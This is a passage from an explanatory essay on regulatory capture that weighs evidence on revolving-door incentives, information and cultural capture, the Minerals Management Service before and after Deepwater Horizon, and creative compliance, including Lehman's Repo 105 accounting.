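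In the model's terms, a job probably has a low λ, because it is usually legal, the official can spend the salary on anything, and the firm gets an employee's work in return. Nobody has to propose a deal either. As De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, each side can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms. Such an arrangement leaves no evidence, so the usual measures against bribery do little to stop it.

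The influence of industry jobs on regulators is hard to study. If officials who were lenient to a firm later work there, the firm may have rewarded them for their leniency. But they may have been lenient because they admired the firm, and applied for a job there for the same reason.

### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) is the most detailed attempt to separate these explanations. It links individual decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent, a temporary exclusive right to an invention. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf, and many advertise that they employ former examiners.

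The patent office is a good place to look for favours to prospective employers. Examiners have a lot of discretion, since their supervisors are busy and mostly approve whatever they decide. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while one who leaves with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. The office's incentive pay, which is based on output rather than strictness, typically adds no more than 10 percent to an examiner's base salary.

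In their 2024 revision, Tabakovic and Wollmann analysed just over a million patent applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015, of which examiners granted 63 percent. Examiners who later joined a law firm granted that firm 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner was to all firms and how successful each firm was with all examiners. Examiners could not have produced the difference by picking easy applications from firms they favoured, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality.

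An examiner might still have had an honest preference for a particular firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms where the examiner could have worked but didn't, reasoning that somebody who took a job in Chicago had probably been interested in other Chicago firms too. In the strictest comparison, examiners who left were about 5 percentage points more likely to grant patents to other firms in their future employer's postal area. The difference was 2.3 points for firms elsewhere in the same city.

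The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Honest admiration does not easily explain this difference, since examiners have no obvious reason to admire a law firm's work more during a boom.

A further test used where patent examiners had studied before they joined the government. People tend to look for work near their old universities, and examiners who left for law firms often did so. These examiners also granted more patents to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, which suggests that loyalty to the area did not explain the extra patents.

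The leniency seems to have affected quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents than would otherwise be expected. They were also broader. An examiner usually makes an applicant narrow a claim by adding qualifications, so the shortest independent claim grows by about 65 words on average. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, that claim grew by 11.5 to 13.9 words less. Both results are consistent with the grant rates, though citations are only a rough measure of quality and the data on claims contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct.

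Each test is open to objections, but it is hard to think of a rival explanation that accounts for all the results at once. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond patents, because few regulators let one junior official make so many decisions with so little supervision. Tabakovic and Wollmann also stress that they have not found explicit deals. An examiner may simply avoid annoying people they will soon ask for a job.

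### Staying just below the line

Most studies can identify officials who use the revolving door only once they have left government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to detect interest in outside jobs among officials still in government. Under American law, senior federal employees may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. The law defines "senior" by basic pay, and the threshold in 2021 was $172,400. Someone paid a dollar less was exempt from these restrictions, although others apply to all staff.

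If nobody cared about the restrictions, the number of employees at each salary should change smoothly around the line. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used about 22 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021 to estimate that smooth pattern for each agency, allowing for the way employees cluster at the top of their pay grades. They then checked whether there were more employees than this pattern predicted just below the line and fewer just above it.

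They found such a pile-up in 33 of the 166 agencies they tested, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They found none at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies with a pile-up tended to be more independent of elected officials, and the industries that lobbied them paid better.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of staff at those 33 agencies were willing to keep their pay lower, by as much as about $6,400 a year, to avoid the restrictions. But the 49 percent figure comes from people whose salaries would otherwise have been just above the level at which the restrictions begin, so it may not apply to the many junior employees who earn far less.

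The estimates have also changed a lot between versions. The April figures in the table below come from *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a conference talk by Drexel's LeBow business school. The July and October figures come from successive drafts by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who used a stricter test of statistical significance in July.

| Version in 2023 | Agencies with a pile-up | Staff who respond | Pay they give up |
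|---|---|---|---|
| April | 13 | 32 percent | $4,000 |
| July | 35 | 31 percent | $11,000 |
| October | 33 | 49 percent | $6,400 |

The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but the evidence that the pile-up is deliberate is stronger. The SEC's staff were exempt from the restrictions for about a decade, until 2014, and an unusual number of them appeared just below the line only after the exemption ended. Employees' promotions and pay rises also slowed as they approached the line, even though those who stopped just below it had better records of promotions and bonuses than their colleagues. Those who stopped there were more likely to leave government, and the ones who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

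This shows that some officials care about outside jobs. To test whether this makes them more lenient, Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the line between 2010 and 2017. After the exemption ended, lawyers just above the line had worse outside job prospects because they could not contact the SEC for a year after leaving. They began to bring more enforcement actions than lawyers just below it, including more contested cases and more fraud allegations. This is what one would expect if the prospect of a job had been holding them back.

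Once the restrictions applied, the share of these lawyers just below the line rose from 64 percent to 94 percent. Another possible explanation is that the few who stayed above it had no interest in leaving and were keen on enforcement anyway. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared lawyers in the same office and year and allowed for length of service, but this does not rule out a difference in motivation.

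They also found that agencies with a pile-up had 15 percent fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies. In the July draft the difference was 51 percent. Neither figure is good evidence of capture, because these agencies differ from the others in many ways and the public does not necessarily benefit from more paperwork.

Congressional staff have responded to a similar pay threshold. After the scandal over the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, Congress passed a law in 2007 that strengthened enforcement of a one-year limit on contacts between former staff and their old colleagues. The limit covered staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, or $130,500 from 2009. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025) examined the pay of 59,471 full-time staff between 2001 and 2016. It found no jump in the number of staff at the threshold before the law took effect, but about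 18 percent more people just below it than just above afterwards.

The pattern was stronger in the Senate, where the ban covered lobbying contacts with every Senate office, than in the House, where it covered only a person's former employers. Each congressional office sets its own salaries, so they are easy to adjust. One senior staffer told Wirsching about a colleague who had turned down a raise to avoid the ban. Staff whose salaries fell below the threshold for the ban were about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists that year or the next, compared with an average of 1.5 percent. They also brought in more revenue in their first year of lobbying than former staff who were subject to the ban.

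These people were not regulators, and Wirsching did not test whether they did favours for anyone. But her results show why it is risky to define a restriction by something the people it covers can control. Some earlier evidence suggested that the 2007 law worked, because fewer staff above the line than somewhat below it became lobbyists. If the staff who most wanted to lobby had moved below the line, that comparison would make the law look more effective than it was.

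### Reasons to be strict

An official who wants a job in industry can also try to impress employers by regulating well. A bank that expects trouble with its regulator may want to hire the examiner who found the most problems at other banks. Economists sometimes call this the "schooling" hypothesis, because officials use their time in government to build skills and a reputation. It implies that the revolving door could make regulators stricter.

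In Laffont and Tirole's condition, a reputation for toughness would act as an extra reward for revealing the truth. With Φ at $10 million and λ at 1, the agency needs a reward of $5 million to be honest. If exposing the firm would raise the agency officials' later earnings elsewhere by $1 million, Congress would need to pay only the other $4 million. So the prospect of industry jobs can discourage honesty if employers hire officials in return for favours, or encourage it if they hire them for their skill.

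Some evidence suggests that industry does not mainly reward regulators for leniency. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, an earlier study of the SEC found that law firms defending companies against the agency tended to hire its harsher lawyers. Other researchers found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense.

In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before taking charge, and 64 percent went there afterwards. Agencies whose heads had private-sector careers took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, and their total penalties were nearly six times as large. They also issued more new regulation, but not more deregulation. A later version is by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, one of whom also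 worked on the research that found evidence of leniency.

This is a correlation, even though Duchin and Wang allowed for lasting differences between agencies and changes from year to year. A president may, for example, choose someone with business experience when an agency already has major cases under way. Strictness also may not always be in the public interest. Agencies under these heads were more likely to issue complicated rules, and Duchin and Wang suggest that complexity may benefit the officials themselves, since firms will later pay for people who understand the rules.

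The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because an official can be strict in general and lenient to one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann found signs of this. Patents from examiners who later left for law firms received about 6 to 9 percent more citations than those from their colleagues, which suggests that these examiners generally made better decisions. The exceptions were the patents they granted to future or possible employers. A study of officials' average strictness alone would miss such favouritism. The SEC study, for example, did not measure whether the harsher lawyers had been lenient to particular defendants.

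### What restrictions on later jobs achieve

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old agency or, under stricter laws, work for firms they regulated. Wirsching counts 43 American states that stop former legislators or their staff from lobbying for up to two years. If industry jobs are a major cause of capture, such laws should change how regulators behave.

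*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices. States adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so Law and Long could compare prices before and after adoption with prices in states that had not yet adopted one. The laws lowered prices for industrial customers, but only temporarily, and had no effect on residential or commercial prices.

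Commissioners do not seem to have simply evaded the laws. In an earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may have reduced both favouritism and competence, with effects on prices that roughly cancelled out. Alternatively, future jobs may never have had much influence on electricity prices. Law and Long's results do not settle which explanation is right.

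Restrictions can also discourage people from entering public service. In 2025 Fisman, Leder-Luis and O'Donnell found that after a state adopted a revolving-door law covering its legislators, fewer new candidates ran for office and fewer incumbents left, so more elections went uncontested. The fall in new candidates was especially large among independents and moderates. Legislators are not regulators, but anyone who accepts a modest government salary partly because it could lead to a better-paid job has a similar reason to stay away. De Chiara and Schwarz note that regulators may accept lower pay when they expect an industry job, so a government that restricts such jobs may have to pay them more.

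Kalmenovitz and colleagues tried to weigh these effects in a simulation based on their payroll data. Extending the federal restriction from one year to two reduced leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing the restriction increased leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These numbers depend on many assumptions, including how much leniency raises an official's later pay. Small effects make sense, though, because officials can avoid the restriction by staying below the pay line, and a longer restriction gives them more reason to stay below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think that better supervision inside agencies might achieve more.

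Firms may also hire former officials for reasons that have little to do with past favours. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the appointees' knowledge. A cooling-off period would reduce the value of that knowledge, whether or not the firm wanted it for honest purposes.

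Most of this research suggests that a single rule for all officials would be too crude. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025, Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo argued for restrictions that vary with the agency a person leaves and the job they take. Of the 6,430 directors and senior executives they examined at S&P 500 companies, 495 had worked in government. The armed forces accounted for 83 of these and the Federal Reserve for 65, while few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the sector where they worked as officials.

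Eckstein and colleagues counted moves but did not measure how anyone behaved in office, so their figures cannot show which agencies need tighter rules. An agency whose staff rarely move to large companies may still have a problem. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers mostly went to law firms, which a count of S&P 500 executives leaves out.

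## When the regulator depends on the industry for facts and outlook

A bank examiner who has no wish to work for a bank still depends on the one she supervises for most of her facts, and after a few years among its staff she may come to see the business much as they do. A cooling-off period before she could take a job in the industry would not help with either problem, because neither comes from the prospect of such a job.

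### Too much information

The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model kept Congress ignorant by staying silent, and a firm can do the same to an agency by withholding its records. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term "information capture" for the opposite tactic, in which a firm sends the agency so much technical material that outsiders, and sometimes the officials themselves, can no longer follow the argument.

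American rulemaking procedure encourages people to overwhelm agencies with information. Before issuing most rules, a federal agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them all. Wagner argues that Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter this information, and that legal doctrines meant to open decisions to the public now reward people for overwhelming the agency. Firms that might later challenge a rule have a particular reason to send everything, since courts often refuse to hear objections that nobody raised with the agency first.

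Suppose the battery regulator proposes its test on spreading fires, and ten manufacturers each reply with 2,000 pages of laboratory results. An engineer who reads 20 pages an hour would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to read them. A consumer group with one engineer and 60 days to comment would get through about a third. The regulator's staff have to deal with all of the results, and the manufacturers are best able to explain them, so the staff would depend on the industry even if every result were accurate.

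*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to test whether businesses influence rules more than other commenters do. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

Lobbyists can also try to change a rule when the White House budget office reviews it before the agency issues it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

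These results fit Wagner's account, but they also fit a more innocent one. Businesses know their own operations best, so they may find more real mistakes in draft rules. A count of changes cannot show whether the public gained or lost from them. It would help to know how often officials accepted claims from businesses that later proved false, and whether they accepted false claims from others at the same rate.

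Other groups sometimes succeed. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially when a coalition of very different organisations sends them. The number of comments seems to matter less. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed two rules that would free those banks from many state laws. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) reports that the OCC received more than 2,700 letters, and that the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. The OCC made some changes but refused to concede the main point.

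### Sharing the industry's outlook

The OCC had helped banks in this way before. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the OCC proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported briefs on Smiley's side, but the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and Citibank won.

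The OCC's officials may have sincerely believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak, a law professor, accepts that this was a plausible view of the public interest, but asks why financial regulators so often found the banks' arguments more convincing than their opponents'. He attributes this to cultural capture, which Engstrom (2013) describes as a "creeping colonization of ideas". Kwak thinks it works through identity, status and relationships.

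People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. In one experiment, officers training with the Swiss army trusted their own platoon more than other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. Financial regulators have better reasons to identify with bankers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 of their former colleagues registered as lobbyists. When a team from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive there introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator.

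An official who finds an argument more convincing from a banker than from a stranger is not necessarily biased, since it can be sensible to trust bankers more about banking. The official's mistakes would be better evidence of bias. An official who trusted bankers as fellow insiders should have made most mistakes in their favour, while one who relied on their knowledge and allowed for their interests should have believed them sometimes too much and sometimes too little.

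Status can make people more persuasive than they deserve to be. Kwak cites a society in which great turtle hunters are listened to more on public affairs, although their skill has nothing to do with politics. In one experiment, people offered more money to players who had been given "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Bankers had several kinds of status before the 2008 financial crisis. They were rich, their firms at one point hired 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight to work, and some of the economists who favoured free financial markets had Nobel Prizes.

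Deferring to a Nobel laureate in economics is not always a mistake, because the prize is some evidence that its winner is right about economics. Deference looks less reasonable when it extends to subjects outside a person's expertise, or when it disappears after a scandal that has no bearing on the argument. Status also cannot explain everything that happened before the financial crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. His conclusion was unwelcome despite his academic prestige. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

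Relationships matter because it is unpleasant to disappoint someone you will see again next week. A study of supermarket cashiers found that their speed depended on how productive the colleagues directly behind them were, but only if they often worked the same shifts. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger whom the US Treasury invited to a meeting in 2009, wrote that he left with more sympathy for the officials and had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit was cookies. Industry has far more opportunities to build relationships with officials than its critics do. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of his agency's 475 meetings over five months.

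This would be the easiest of Kwak's three routes to test. An agency could move its examiners between banks at random, much as the patent office randomly assigns applications to examiners. If examiners became more lenient the longer they stayed at a bank, and their replacements found serious problems in the same records, the banks' arguments alone would not explain the leniency.

Nobody seems to have proved that cultural capture occurred in banking, and Kwak does not claim to have done so. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he again conceded that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes. For instance, presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already wanted to deregulate finance. Kwak also notes that people have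 always cared about status and friendship, so these alone can't explain why deregulation came when it did. He suggests that they became more important as finance grew more complicated and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened.

His theory at least predicts that some agencies will resist industry better than others. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually want to protect the environment, and large environmental organisations can keep in touch with its staff much as companies do. Before 2010, by contrast, no federal financial regulator had consumer protection as its main purpose.

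### Examiners who work inside the bank

American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, much as some AI companies now give outside evaluators a place inside the firm. This helps with the information problem, because resident examiners can see far more than an inspector who visits for a few days. But they also work alongside the people they are supposed to criticise and need those people's cooperation.

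In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted an outside appraisal of its supervision. According to PBS, he gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access. Beim found that examiners needed the bankers' goodwill to get their work done, and that many avoided confrontation for fear of losing it. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks from Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes his report as describing "excessive deference" to banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

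This is good evidence that dependence on a bank for facts can affect an examiner's behaviour. But some of the problems Beim found had less to do with banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened the findings by making them revise until everyone agreed. A timid organisation might do this even if it had no particular sympathy for the industry.

Beim recommended hiring expert examiners, and Carmen Segarra seemed to fit that description. She was a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*. The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio, which ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* describes as the public's first chance to hear regulators supervise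 a powerful bank in real time.

Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a policy for handling conflicts of interest. Her boss spent a tense 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to change this conclusion, according to an extract from ProPublica's story reprinted by Boing Boing (2014). Segarra offered to go through the evidence with more senior officials and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. Her boss did not accept the offer, and she lost her job the next week.

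That offer matters because a boss who merely disagreed could have let her submit the finding and then overruled it. Pressing her to withdraw it suggests the boss did not want it on record at all. But this is one dispute, and the dismissal may have other explanations. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive and had complained about her. Goldman says her concerns were off base, according to WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. The recordings are better evidence of how supervisors talked than of whether Segarra was right about the policy.

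The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that examiners can hold back even when they have found the problem. In its review the following month, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix others they had identified. More information would not have solved the second problem. The Federal Reserve also blamed a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision, so the supervisors may have held back because they believed their superiors wanted a lighter touch, whether or not they saw the world as bankers did.

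### The dispute over the Minerals Management Service

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig that April killed 11 people and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil.

The Minerals Management Service's (MMS) reputation for capture rests partly on evidence that its officials shared the industry's outlook. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO told Congress that the agency largely saw itself as industry's partner (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). Drawing on a Washington Post investigation, Downsizing Government's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010) adds that companies often wrote the agency's regulations. Kwak quotes an MMS employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who said that almost all the inspectors there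 had worked for oil companies "out on these same platforms". Some had been friends with people in the industry all their lives.

The best-known scandal does less to explain why regulators approved an unsafe well than it seems to, because it mainly involved staff who didn't oversee drilling. As Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time*, the 2008 investigation that uncovered gifts and sexual relationships focused mainly on a group of about 50 people in the Colorado-based revenue division, who accepted royalties from companies in oil and gas instead of cash. The engineers and inspectors who dealt with offshore drilling worked in a different division near the Gulf of Mexico.

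Carrigan instead blames the political demand for oil, which had been growing for years. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that discussed offshore regulation substantially. In the next 14 years there was only one hearing on regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Public opinion also shifted toward economic growth. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that they would put the environment ahead of growth, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

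The industry's safety record made this easier. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College site, argues that in speeding up permits, the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.

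The government preferred another explanation, that an agency that earned money from drilling would be reluctant to restrict it. In the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010), Ken Salazar, the secretary in charge of the agency, announced that he would separate leasing, safety and revenue collection. The national commission on the spill also criticised the agency's competing missions and what the Interior Department's *Draft Discussion* summarises as a chronic lack of resources.

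Carrigan disputes this account too. *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan, 2014) identifies conflicting missions and excessive collaboration as the two popular explanations for the agency's failure. *Reform in Real Time* points out that revenue collection was already separate in practice. Before the spill, critics in Congress had mostly complained that the divisions cooperated too little and that the government therefore failed to collect all the money it was owed. Leasing and safety did work closely together, but Carrigan found that they still did after the break-up, in the same New Orleans office and with the same computer system. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges similar explanations for the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

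His argument is strongest on revenue. Leasing and safety staff stayed close after 2010, which shows that the reform was weak but not that the two jobs never conflicted.

The explanations make different predictions, so better evidence could help settle the dispute. If the MMS followed political demand, it should have become stricter when politicians wanted it to, even at the industry's expense. This happened after the spill, when the Interior Department suspended deep-water drilling, issued a similar suspension after a court overturned the first, and approved no deep-water permit under its new requirements until February 2011. A thoroughly captured agency would not normally behave this way. But intense publicity can free a captured agency from the industry's influence for a while, so the months after the spill are weak evidence about the years before it.

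A decision from those earlier years would be a better test. Since the early 1990s the agency had worked with the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, on plans under which companies would identify and manage their own safety risks. It began preliminary work on a rule in 2006 but made the plans compulsory only after the spill. Drafts, emails and records of meetings might show why. If officials wanted to act sooner but gave up because companies objected, that would support the capture explanation. If companies put up little resistance but nobody in Congress or the White House was interested, that would support Carrigan's explanation. If managers moved safety staff to other work to meet lease-sale targets, conflicting duties would be the more likely cause.

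These explanations can overlap. Oil companies lobby Congress as well as regulators, so they may have created some of the political demand that Carrigan describes. The polls suggest that they didn't create all of it, though companies can influence public opinion too.

In July 2026, the government reversed part of the reform. Under the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, it put offshore leasing and safety back into one agency but kept revenue collection separate. The department argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed failures by companies, not the MMS's structure. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Juliette Kayyem, who helped to direct the response to the spill, told E&E News that when leasing and safety are combined, the push for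 licensing "starts to overwhelm" (*Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

The merger may be better evidence than the break-up of whether the two duties conflict. New safety rules arrived at the same time as the break-up, so their effects are hard to separate, but this time the existing rules stay in force. A fall in enforcement after the merger would therefore be some evidence of a conflict. It would not be conclusive, because the department also wants the new agency to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda, and political pressure to drill could also reduce enforcement.

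### What regulators lose by keeping their distance

The MMS understandably hired inspectors from oil platforms, since few other people would have known what a badly maintained platform looked like. Carolita Kallaur, a senior MMS official, argued in 2001 that collaboration with industry and scientists was especially valuable in completely unfamiliar working environments such as deep water. Mistakes could also do the most damage in deep water, so the agency depended most on what companies told it where it had the most reason to treat that information with caution.

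Some reforms after the spill came from the same collaboration. The safety plans that the government made compulsory in October 2010 followed practices the American Petroleum Institute had already recommended. This complicates the complaint that the industry wrote the agency's rules. Officials still have to check what a company's draft leaves out, but they would be foolish to reject a useful safety measure because the industry wrote it.

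Experience in industry does not always make regulators deferential. Segarra had spent her career helping banks comply with rules before she became one of the New York Fed's more stubborn examiners. A ban on hiring from the industry would probably have kept her out.

Kwak accepts that the close relationships behind cultural capture can also help regulators and firms share information and cooperate. He cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggesting that an agency can learn more from a firm's behaviour when their preferences are closer. An agency that kept companies at a distance might therefore be more independent but less informed. It would also have to rely more on their written submissions, which Wagner argues are already too numerous for anyone to check.

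## Obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose

Even an independent and well-informed regulator has to put its rules into words, and firms can read those words before they decide what to do. The regulator's officials have to anticipate every product and transaction that a rule ought to cover, including some that nobody has invented yet, while a firm's lawyers need to find only one way around the finished text.

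Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to build a home battery, and the regulator's definition covers 99 of them. The rule would reach 99 percent of batteries if manufacturers went on building them as before. But if the required test adds $30 to the cost of a battery, and the hundredth design costs only $10 more to build, every manufacturer has a reason to switch to it. Before long the rule may cover almost no batteries. The regulator can extend its definition to the hundredth design, but manufacturers will then look for a gap in the new one.

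### Creative compliance and regulatory arbitrage

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this behaviour creative compliance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). A firm that practises it arranges its affairs to satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Unlike a manufacturer with a false certificate, the firm can let an inspector read all its paperwork, because its defence is that it did exactly what the rule required.

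Regulatory arbitrage, a closely related idea, happens when parties exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment", as the legal scholar Victor Fleischer put it in the abstract of his 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (reposted by the blogger amarbheenick, 2010). They change the deal's legal form to cut their regulatory costs, but leave its economics much as they were. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives two examples from technology companies. Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that less of its user data would fall under strict European privacy laws, and Uber organised its business so that it could classify its workers as non-employees.

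The two ideas overlap, but arbitrage does not always defeat a rule's purpose. American law lets many small companies choose whether to pay tax as corporations or as partnerships, and a company that picks the cheaper option is using the choice as intended. In harder cases, people disagree about what the law was meant to allow. Cornut St-Pierre notes in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* that some writers equate tax avoidance with ordinary planning, while others group it with fraud.

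Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the price difference it exploits. If gold is cheaper in London than in New York, traders buy it in London and sell it in New York until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, points out that regulatory arbitrage does not work this way. If a rule adds $8 to the cost of a loan in one legal form and nothing in another, the $8 difference remains after a thousand banks have switched, because switching does not change the rule. A regulator therefore can't expect the market to close a loophole.

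Pollman, writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019), asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage. She starts with Fleischer's list of constraints, which includes the law, transaction costs, professional and ethical limits, and politics. Transaction costs help explain why large organisations do so much regulatory arbitrage. If lawyers charge $1 million to design a loan that avoids an $8 cost, a bank must make more than 125,000 such loans to save money, and a small bank may never make that many.

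### How Lehman Brothers made $50 billion disappear

The investment bank Lehman Brothers did something similar with its own debts before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Like other investment banks, it borrowed heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. The bank calls this a sale and repurchase, but it works like a loan with the bonds as collateral.

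American accounting rules normally treated a repo as a loan, so the bonds stayed on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it received appeared as a debt. This treatment depended on whether the bank still had effective control of the bonds. One condition of effective control was that the bank held enough cash to buy replacements if the other side failed to return them. The accounting guidance indicated that a bank met this condition if it received about $98 in cash for every $100 of bonds.

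Lehman instead handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 in cash, which is why people there called the transaction Repo 105. Lehman reasoned that because $100 would not buy $105 of replacement bonds, it had given up control of the bonds and could record the transaction as a sale. The extra collateral made the deal worse for Lehman as a borrower, but let the bank say it had not borrowed.

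A simplified bank of roughly Lehman's size illustrates the effect. It starts with $350 billion in securities, $325 billion in debts, and $25 billion in equity, which is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. A few days before the end of the quarter, it raises $50 billion and uses the cash to repay other debts. The table ignores interest and gives all amounts in billions of dollars.

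| | At the start | Ordinary repo, after repaying debts | Repo 105, cash received | Repo 105, after repaying debts | After the buy-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 297.5 | 297.5 | 350 |
| Cash | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim to the extra collateral | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **350** | **350** | **350** | **300** | **350** |
| Debts | 325 | 325 | 325 | 275 | 325 |
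| Equity | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Assets ÷ equity** | **14** | **14** | **14** | **12** | **14** |

With an ordinary repo, the bank replaces $50 billion of old debts with $50 billion of new debt, so its total debt does not change. With Repo 105, it removes $52.5 billion of securities from its books and records $50 billion in cash and a $2.5 billion claim for the extra collateral, but no new debt. When it uses the cash to repay old debts, its assets and debts both fall by $50 billion. The ratio of assets to equity, a common measure of how much risk a bank is taking, falls from 14 to 12.

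The bank publishes its accounts at this point. A few days into the next quarter, it borrows $50 billion again and buys back the securities. It was always obliged to buy them back, so it was never less indebted.

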